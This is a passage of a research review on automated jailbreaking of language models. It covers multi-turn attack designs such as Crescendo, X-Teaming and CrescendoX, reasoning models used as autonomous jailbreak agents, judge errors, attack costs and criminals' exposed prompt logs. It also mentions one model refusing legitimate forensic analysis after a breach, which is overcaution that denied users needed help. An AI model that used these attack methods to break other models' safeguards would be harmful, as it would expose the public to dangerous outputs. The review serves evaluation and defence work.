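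One possible cause is that the target was also learning in those runs. A target that learns to refuse most attacks leaves the attacker with only a few that work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by keeping the target fixed. The attacks narrowed sooner, to 0.50 halfway through training, compared with 0.89 against a learning target. By the end the two were almost level, so the learning target had delayed the narrowing but not prevented it.

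The reward is a more likely cause. It depended only on success, and successful attacks were already more alike than the rest in the first round of training. Each update made the model write more attacks like these, so the next round had less variety to learn from. By the end, more than 80% of the attacks in two of the three versions that Tava ran began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still worked about half the time in those versions. The model had largely stopped using approaches that exposed real weaknesses because another worked slightly more often.

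Tava's count of the three-word sequences that attacks had in common would have missed all this. By that measure, variety hardly changed during training, because attacks with the same opening and idea can differ in almost every later phrase. Each version had only one run, however, and the early results varied a good deal by chance.

Both of Tava's studies used single-turn attacks on one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose training included conversations, also found that variety tended to collapse, and two published remedies did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues offer an optional bonus for attacks that differ from others in their group, but only if they already score well enough, so varied failures don't earn it. *SEMA* reports a range of tactics, but its examples come from different training runs. Tava's runs also differed from one another, even though the attacks within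 each run became less varied.

Systems that don't update model weights can also come to rely on a few techniques. AutoRISE's score included a bonus for variety, yet in one long run three of its starting techniques produced 90% of the successes. In another, against more resistant targets, two techniques that the agent had added produced 97%. JailbreakSkill partly guards against this by keeping old strategies in its library and ranking strategies in a way that gives neglected ones another chance. That variety is useful. On HarmBench, for each target, about 11 of the 16 starting strategies succeeded on at least one request where all the others failed, although with one try each, some of those successes were probably luck.

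## Which parts of a combined attack do the work

An attack system's success rate depends on its strategies, how it writes prompts, how many prompts it may send and the judge that counts its successes. You can't tell from a high rate alone which of these made the difference. Still, in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluated attacks only by success rate.

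### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many jailbreak comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both figures may be correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better.

One of their examples is a published comparison on a version of Llama 2, in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and the token-string search of Zou and colleagues scored 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per request and in effect needed only one success, while the token-string search got a single reply. Even if a model has only a 1% chance of complying each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

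$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Simply repeating a question can appear to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 attacks 50 times, without disguising the questions and with the randomness of the replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best attack in the original study reached 88% with about as many tries, though a different judge scored the replies.

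Judges also make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one model than on another. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it counts by mistake. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer even though the two are equally vulnerable.

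Studies of multi-turn attacks can also differ in how many turns they allow, how often the attacker may retry a turn, and whether it may start over with a new plan.

### The five parts in MT-JailBench

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, holds these conditions fixed and divides every attack into five parts. The strategy is the general idea, such as posing as a teacher to the library chatbot. Prompt writing turns the idea into messages, and the judge scores the replies. When a message fails, prompt repair rewrites it. Control determines whether to move on, retry the turn, start over or stop.

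The study compares five attacks. Crescendo escalates gradually, and X-Teaming follows plans it revises along the way. Chain of Attack (CoA) writes several sequences of prompts in advance and picks one. Foot-In-The-Door starts with a harmless request and moves towards the goal in small steps. ActorBreaker, also known as ActorAttack, builds each conversation around a person or thing connected to the topic.

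| Attack | Strategy | When it writes prompts | When it retries a turn | Judge's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | One, fixed | During the conversation | The target refuses | 1 to 5 |
| CoA | One, fixed | In advance | The reply gets no closer to the goal | Yes or no |
| Foot-In-The-Door | One, fixed | In advance | The target refuses | Yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | New for each goal | In advance | The target refuses | 1 to 5 |
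| X-Teaming | New for each goal | During the conversation | The score does not improve | 1 to 5 |

All five used the same 159 HarmBench goals and the same attacker model (Qwen 2.5 32B), with at most five turns per conversation. The four targets in the main comparison were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models.

### What a larger budget buys

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack under two limits. The generous one allowed up to 50 prompts per goal and followed each method's original design. The tight one allowed ten prompts, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They counted successes both by the attack's own judge and by agreement among three judges. These are the results on GPT-4o.

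| Attack | Own judge, 50 prompts | Own judge, 10 prompts | Three judges, 50 prompts | Three judges, 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

The tight limit cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8% and X-Teaming's by 16 percentage points. Both methods normally abandon a failed plan and start again. Under the generous limit, ActorBreaker could build conversations around five different people or things, and X-Teaming could try ten plans. The tight limit allowed each only one, so it reduced the variety of their attacks as well as the number of prompts.

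Crescendo rose by only five points, or eight goals, which may be chance. The generous limit gave it up to ten retries per turn instead of three, but no fresh starts. It might still benefit from a larger budget that includes them, since Crescendo's way of writing prompts benefited from the first few fresh starts in a later experiment.

GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. CoA fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo stayed at 24% to 25%.

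### How the judge changes the ranking

The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree that an attack had worked. The judges were CoA's, Foot-In-The-Door's own and a five-point judge that the other attacks use.

The CoA and Foot-In-The-Door judges are both fairly lenient and usually give similar success rates. But on Foot-In-The-Door's conversations, CoA's judge counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-In-The-Door's judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to it.

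Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and it may reject some real successes. It also favours Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, whose successes had already passed the five-point judge, the strictest of the three. Foot-In-The-Door may also have stopped too soon. If its own judge scored turn three as a success, the attack would have ended there, even if a later turn might have passed the other two judges.

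With the tight limit and all three judges, Crescendo rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and Foot-In-The-Door dropped from third to last. Crescendo also came first on both Llama models, but X-Teaming led on GPT-5, with 25.2% to Crescendo's 18.3%. Some of the apparent progress since Crescendo therefore came from looser limits and more lenient judges.

### Swapping one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its prompt writing with that of each of the other attacks in turn. They kept the best version, then did the same for repair and finally for control. They attacked GPT-4o with up to 20 prompts per goal.

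Prompt writing explained most of the variation in success rate. Replacing Crescendo's prompt writer lowered the rate substantially, while better repair and control raised it moderately. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each prompt based on the conversation so far, which may explain their advantage.

In this experiment, though, "prompt writing" includes the strategy, because each prompt writer used its own. The results therefore can't separate the effect of gradual escalation from how well Crescendo's instructions turn that idea into messages. The other prompt writers also had less to work with than usual. ActorBreaker's had only one person or thing, and X-Teaming's had only one plan.

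The order of the swaps matters too. Five versions of each of three parts make 125 possible attacks, and this procedure tests at most 13 of them. The researchers tried the other prompt writers only with Crescendo's repair and control. One of those writers might have done better with X-Teaming's repair, but the researchers tested that repair only after choosing Crescendo's writer. They say they did not try to search every combination.

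The experiment gave control little opportunity to improve the attacks. To make the parts interchangeable, the researchers replaced CoA's ability to return to an earlier turn with a simple retry. The experiment's limits also ruled out starting over, which is how ActorBreaker and X-Teaming normally recover from a bad plan.

Control may help an attack more when it includes editing the conversation. In tests by Wei, Lee and Erichson, trimming the history of failed X-Teaming attacks roughly doubled the gain from five more turns. Most of that benefit came from deleting early prompts, since going back to the most successful turn without deleting them gained only 1.7 points more than continuing from the end.

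### One strategy many times or many strategies

X-Teaming and the systems with strategy libraries are built on the assumption that varied strategies help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running two prompt writers up to 15 times on each goal. Both writers were combined with X-Teaming's repair and control. X-Teaming's writer used a different strategy from a prepared pool each time, while Crescendo's always used the same strategy, with enough randomness that its conversations differed.

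Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly to about the same level. The distinct strategies also added little variety. X-Teaming's opening prompts varied slightly more between runs than Crescendo's, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers averaged over all turns, possibly because conversations that start differently converge as they approach the same goal.

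An attacker therefore doesn't always need many strategies, because repeated attempts with one good strategy can find many of the same weaknesses. If the library chatbot sometimes complies when the attacker poses as a teacher, 15 different conversations as a teacher may work as well as one conversation as each of 15 characters.

The experiment is weaker evidence that strategies don't matter. Two methods can end level after many runs even if one is much better. If one method succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and every run is independent, their success rates after 15 runs are

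$$1 - 0.5^{15} \approx 99.99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$$

The two writers also differed in ways other than variety, so a cleaner test would give one writer the same strategy 15 times and then 15 different strategies. Crescendo's single strategy is also unusually broad, and much broader than an instruction to pose as a teacher, because gradual escalation can take a different route through a topic each time.

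New strategies can still help against resistant targets, as JailbreakSkill's gains on GPT-5.4 suggest. They can also help developers, who need to find more than one weakness.

### Recombining the best parts

Zhang and colleagues then built a new attack, CrescendoX, from Crescendo's prompt writing and X-Teaming's repair and control. With up to five turns and 20 prompts, it beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 target models. The table shows some of these results.

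| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |

This is good evidence that the parts work outside the attacks they came from. The researchers chose the parts using only GPT-4o, so the other 20 models were a test of that choice. Some leads are tiny, and the lead on Gemini 3 Pro is only one goal, but a consistent lead across 19 models is unlikely to be luck.

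Both exceptions are Claude models. X-Teaming almost never succeeded on them, and adding its repair and control to Crescendo's prompt writing gave slightly worse results than Crescendo alone. The best combination evidently depends on the target model.

CrescendoX also probably used more retries than Crescendo within the same limit, because it inherited X-Teaming's rule of moving on only when a reply beats the best score so far. Crescendo moves on unless the judge gives a reply the lowest score. The results also come from the five-point judge alone, without the check by three judges. That judge both steered the attacks and counted their successes, so an attack that keeps retrying for a higher score has more chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

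Zhang and colleagues also tested CrescendoX against three published defences on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. Two of the defences rewrite prompts or replies, and the third checks the conversation for unsafe turns. On Llama 3 70B, the attack succeeded 79.1% to 84.1% of the time with a defence and 88.7% without one. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 80.4% to 86.2% of the time with a defence and 84.3% without one.

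Some newer models resist the older attacks much better. In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker for five turns on 159 HarmBench goals. X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of the goals against Llama 3.3 70B, but on only 23.9% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna. ActorBreaker succeeded on 32.7%, 11.3% and 8.2% against the same three models. X-Teaming succeeded more often than ActorBreaker on all six targets in the study, so the ranking was more stable than the success rates.

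### How far to trust the judges

The three judges in MT-JailBench are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they can make the same mistakes. When GPT-4o is also the target, it grades its own replies. The study didn't check these verdicts against human labels, so other researchers' findings about judges matter a good deal.

Judges performed worst in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models. On a balanced sample, they were right only slightly more often than chance. However, the researchers had kept only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, and left many replies that a judge had already misclassified.

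*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results. Of six common judges tested on 400 replies, including refusals, the best was JADES, which agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT's grader, which also works in steps, reached 89.5%. Judges that used a single overall verdict from a model did worse.

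Mu also tested the judges on 330 replies without explicit refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successes. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the replies, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. Its scores imply that it counted about 85 successes, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real ones. These mistakes partly cancel out, so its total is fairly close to the human count. However, an attacker model that uses the individual verdicts as feedback would still learn from the wrong ones.

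The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a judge can do well on a mix of refusals and clear successes but badly on the borderline replies that an attack produces while searching. Mu's test sets also came from the teams behind two of the judges, including JADES, and this may have given those judges an advantage.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) tested how well three models judge whole conversations by comparing their verdicts with human labels on 279 examples. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86% on F1, which combines the share of successful attacks a judge finds with the share of its success verdicts that are correct. GPT-4o mini scored 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as one of two judges to measure the success rates in MultiBreak.

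Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with each of two human reviewers on 81% to 82% of 288 replies, while the reviewers agreed with each other on only 76%.

Asking several judges helps less than it seems to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. High agreement can also come simply from one verdict being very common. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, had three models judge whether a small model had failed at ordinary tasks, and pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

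$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the judges voted independently at their usual rates. For one pair, $P_o$ was 0.867 and $P_e$ was 0.873, so kappa was about −0.05. Almost every verdict was "failed", and the judges agreed no more often than independent votes would have. The study had only 45 tasks, none of them about harmful content, but the same problem can affect a jailbreak test in which nearly every attack succeeds or nearly every attack fails.

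Judge errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it will count about 26% of impossible goals as successes after 15 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several apparent successes per goal instead of stopping at the first. The same concern applies to MT-JailBench's 15-run experiment, which dropped each goal after its first success.

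### Whether a successful reply is useful

Even an attack correctly judged successful may not give the attacker anything useful. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, found that replies help an attacker most when they are both informative and actionable, and built a separate score based on those two qualities. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies into finer categories, including one for replies that miss the user's harmful intent but have nothing to do with the request. For example, a library chatbot might respond to a question about a book's ending with a history of the publisher, without refusing the request or revealing the ending.

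For *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), two people reviewed 50 replies that a model judge had counted as successes and found that 32% were vague, incomplete or buried in role play, with no actionable information. The researchers still regard these as safety failures because the target model went along with a harmful request. Counting them as successes makes sense for a developer looking for weaknesses, but it overstates what an attacker gained.

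When a strong model does comply, though, the jailbreak may barely affect the quality of its answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning, lost only 7.7%. The jailbreaks were fixed templates, and 19 of the 28 put the text into a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. With the jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers, such as role play, the larger models lost less than 10% of their accuracy.

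## What automation changes about the scale of attacks

A person writing jailbreaks by hand needs skill and can hold only a few conversations at a time, while an attacker model can hold thousands at once for anyone who pays for it. The argument that automation makes jailbreaking scale combines four claims: attempts are inexpensive, the model supplies the skill instead of the person, repeated attempts raise the chance of success, and defenders cannot raise the cost of an attack. The first claim is true, but the other three are only partly true. If all four were fully true, the number of successful jailbreaks would depend mainly on how much people were willing to spend.

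### What an attempt costs

*AMT-X* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attack system, reports average fees of 6.7 US cents per attack in one run against six models. Less than a third of that went to the attacker model and the rest to the targets' replies. At that price, a thousand attacks would cost 67 dollars. A more resistant target would cost more, because successful attacks in the run took fewer than three turns on average, while one failed attack took 15. For single-prompt attacks, *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that five rounds of rewriting a prompt and sending it to GPT-4o cost less than two cents.

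*The Trojan Example* presents this as the cost of a jailbreak, but it is the cost of five tries, whether or not any of them works. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per success instead:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average amount spent on each goal. At 6.7 cents per attack, each success costs about 13 cents if half the attacks work. If only one in a hundred works, each success costs 6.70 dollars, which is still less than most people would charge for an hour's work.

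An inexpensive model can also serve as the judge. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and judges of varying ability. Better judges picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, but the share of goals with at least one success in 25 tries hardly changed.

An attacker may also want a jailbreak that keeps working. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations drawn from 67 known techniques on four leading models. Of these combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and an attacker could then reuse it until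 the developer blocked it.

The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could estimate only a minimum cost for those models. They fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up messages, so an attacker that adapts to the model's replies might do better.

### How repeated attempts add up

If an attack has the same chance $p$ of working on every goal, and each try is independent, the share of goals it achieves within $k$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With a 10% chance per try, ten tries succeed on 65% of goals. Real goals differ in difficulty, so the calculation needs a separate chance $p_i$ for each of the $n$ goals:

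$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose an attacker wants the endings of many novels from the library chatbot. For half of the novels, each try has a 20% chance of success. The other half are so new that the chatbot has no information about their endings, so no prompt can work. The average chance per try is still 10%, but ten tries per novel now succeed on only 45% of the novels, because many of the tries are spent on the impossible half. The table adds a case in which success on that half is very unlikely but possible.

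| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every novel | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 20% on half, none on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 19% on half, 1% on the rest | 10% | 49% | 82% |

The last two cases look almost the same after ten tries but are 32 points apart after a hundred. A test with ten tries per goal therefore reveals little about what a patient attacker could achieve, which depends on whether the remaining goals are impossible or just unlikely.

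Earlier studies of Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request, found that the share of requests for which no copy had succeeded after $N$ tries fell roughly as a power law, $N^{-\nu}$, with a constant exponent $\nu$. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes this. In its model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success per try follows a bell curve across requests. Easy requests succeed early, leaving mostly the hardest ones, and the exponent slowly rises with the number of tries. If so, a developer who extrapolated a power law from a small test would underestimate how many requests would succeed after a very large number of tries.

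Biroli tested the statistical model on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When fitted to results from at most 100 altered copies of each request, it predicted the results for 10,000. It applies only when the alterations are independent, so it doesn't cover the combined multi-turn attacks, or PAIR and other attacks that adapt after each refusal.

Tries also add up only if they differ. If the target's settings remove all randomness from its replies, sending it the same prompt a hundred times is one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting how many distinct replies each goal produced, a check that its researchers adopted after having to rerun their own experiment. It also gives an exact way to estimate success from stored results. If $k_b$ of $M$ stored tries at goal $b$ succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains at least one success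 is

$$1 - \binom{M - k_b}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If the library chatbot gave away an ending in two of ten tries, a random five of those tries would include at least one success 78% of the time.

Some of the successes counted over repeated tries are judging errors. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request a hundred times, their judge counted at least one success on half of the requests, but a check for refusal phrases counted at least one on every request. The researchers' informal reading suggested 42%. They leave open whether the real successes show that safety training only makes harmful answers less likely, or whether sampling that often mostly produces odd replies that get past a judge. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons of attacks don't control for the number of tries.

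Writing more attacks doesn't help much if the target resists all of them. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) used GPT-5 to help produce 1,500 five-prompt scripts, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Averaged over the two sets, the scripts succeeded about 65% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 0.1% of the time (two of the 1,500) against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each set followed a single template, so a model that resists the template is likely to resist nearly every script made from it.

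### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026; first circulated in 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can supply the jailbreaking skill itself. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers gave four of these models a page of instructions and a harmful request to pursue, then left each one to talk on its own to nine target models for ten turns. With 70 requests, this came to 25,200 prompts. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

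The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target at any turn. Each request had 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total, in which this could happen. The figures for individual models vary much more.

| Attacker | Target | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | Any of the nine | 68 of 70 (97.14%) |
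| DeepSeek-R1 | Any of the nine | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Qwen3 235B | Any of the nine | 9 of 70 (12.86%) |
| Any of the four | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Any of the four | GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61.43%) |
| Any of the four | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (2.86%) |

The relevant success rate is about 97% for someone who will take an answer from any model, but 3% for someone who needs Claude 4 Sonnet in particular. Even the figures for single targets combine results from four attackers. The share of individual replies that got the top score was low, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime.

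Two control experiments suggest that the attackers contributed to the jailbreaks' success. When the researchers sent the requests directly, the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained as a reasoning model, as the attacker with the same instructions, only four of 900 replies got the top score. But reasoning ability wasn't enough by itself. Qwen3 235B, also a reasoning model, often revealed its plan to the target or confused its own role with the target's.

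Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts, but this is more true of using an automated attack system than of building one. A short order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. The full instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, suggested persuasive approaches and ways to handle refusals. The attacking models mostly used the suggested approaches and added little of their own. Some of the skill was therefore in the instructions, which an expert has to write only once.

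The attackers' ability to respond to the model's replies may have mattered more than the number of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts but gave top-scoring replies on 71% of requests here. The studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough.

Human skill still makes a large difference on some models. When Timm and colleagues had experts assemble 500 combinations from the study's pool of techniques, the share that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the experts also found none. Success rates for the two weaker models followed a similar pattern across the five fields with and without experts, so the experts seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

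*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on a public platform that sets challenges in attacking language models. Across 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Successful manual attempts were typically about five times faster, and manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea. The 5.2% of users who chose to automate any of their attempts may have been more skilled than the rest, which would make automation look more effective than it is.

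### The gap between attacker and target

If the success of an automated jailbreak depends on the attacking model's skill, more capable models should be better attackers. Panfilov and colleagues tested this on 600 or more pairs of models, with 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. For each pair, they ran up to four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and one based on human persuasion techniques) and kept the best result. They measured the models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

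An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was high while the attacker was well ahead, fell steeply as the target caught up, and levelled out near zero once the target was far ahead. If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

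The logarithms stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line that is easier to fit. The gap $\delta$ is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, and the median values were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. At these values, an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro should succeed on about 65% of goals against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%.

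The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. But all of those targets scored higher than every attacker, so this comparison covers only the lower part of the curve.

Four early Llama models, all three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3, resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability scores. Llama 2's resistance came with a loss of usefulness, as it is known for refusing harmless requests too. The smaller Llama 3 had probably been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A developer can evidently make a model harder to jailbreak without making it more capable.

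The researchers used the median line to forecast how well human testers would do against future models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula predicts a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. Human testing would therefore become less productive as models improve, and developers would have to rely more on automated testing.

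This forecast's direction is more believable than its numbers. A three-point difference between two very high exam scores cuts the predicted rate by about four-fifths, and a few faulty questions could produce that difference. MMLU-Pro also doesn't measure persuasion. Attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and mathematics, but better models tend to do better at everything. People also carry what they learn from one goal to the next, which the four attacks did not. A small model trained to attack, like those in PsychJail and *SEMA*, could do much better than its exam score suggests.

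Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression" in which each generation of models gets better at breaking other models' safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues' results complicate this warning. On their curve, success depends on the gap between attacker and target, so the success rate should stay about the same if both improve at the same pace. A new, stronger attacker does endanger older models that are still in use, and automation scales best against models that have fallen behind in this way.

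### Whether defenders can raise the cost

Defenders can make attacks take more prompts without stopping them all. *TRACE* scores a defence by how many times it multiplies the number of prompts per success. If an attack normally uses ten prompts per goal and succeeds half the time, it needs 20 prompts per success. If a defence raises this to 20 prompts per goal and lowers the success rate to 5%, the attack needs 400 prompts per success, and the defence scores 20. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking leading models already varies more than a hundredfold between developers.

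Even a simple defense can make automated attacks less successful. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed reminder to every message sent to the target models, telling them to refuse if any earlier prompt contained a harmful request. DeepSeek-R1, the attacker with the highest success rate, then got top-scoring replies to only five of 900 prompts. The test covered ten requests, and the researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless ones.

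Providers can also ban accounts, which none of the cost figures above takes into account. Let $c$ be the price of an attempt, $p$ its chance of success, $d$ the chance that it leads to a ban and $m$ the price of a new account. A success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so it costs

$$\frac{c + d\,m}{p}$$

Suppose an attempt costs 6.7 cents and works 10% of the time. Without bans, each success costs 67 cents on average. If one attempt in twenty leads to a ban and a new account costs $10, each success costs $5.67, more than eight times as much. The ban rate and account price are invented, and real figures are hard to find because researchers usually test models with permission or without anyone trying to stop them. Still, repetition is riskier outside a laboratory because each extra attempt, besides costing a little money, gives the provider another chance to notice.

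Stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate users. According to *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's threat research group Talos, the model-hosting company Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026, and its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. The refusal delayed the company's response.

### Open-weight models and real misuse

An attacker can avoid these obstacles by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No provider can ban the user's account or watch the conversation, and the user can train the model not to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attacker models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of six models by the data company Scale AI, which used 1,849 human-written single-turn prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight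 model gave harmful and usable help on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%.

This test supports the objection that many attackers don't need an automated jailbreak, because a single handwritten prompt is often enough. It doesn't show that open-weight models comply with plain requests. The prompts used 20 different tactics to get the model to comply, so many were already simple jailbreaks.

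In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed prompt logs and other files that criminals had left exposed. It found no sophisticated techniques for getting around refusals. Many attackers just claimed to own the system they were targeting, or said that the work was for a security competition. Others split a job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. The false claims disguise a request and the splitting weakens it, but people came up with both methods without an attacker model.

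The models sometimes refused, but often to little effect. One built the basic tools for flooding websites with traffic before it objected to the attacker's plans. Another attacker argued for a long time with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Most of the logged attackers still preferred closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so jailbreaking closed models is still useful to attackers even though open-weight models are available.

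The logs come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful ones may use better methods. The attackers in these logs automated crimes on a large scale, but not jailbreaks. One group built a system called Hephaestus that divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow task and none with the whole goal. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any of the agents refused.

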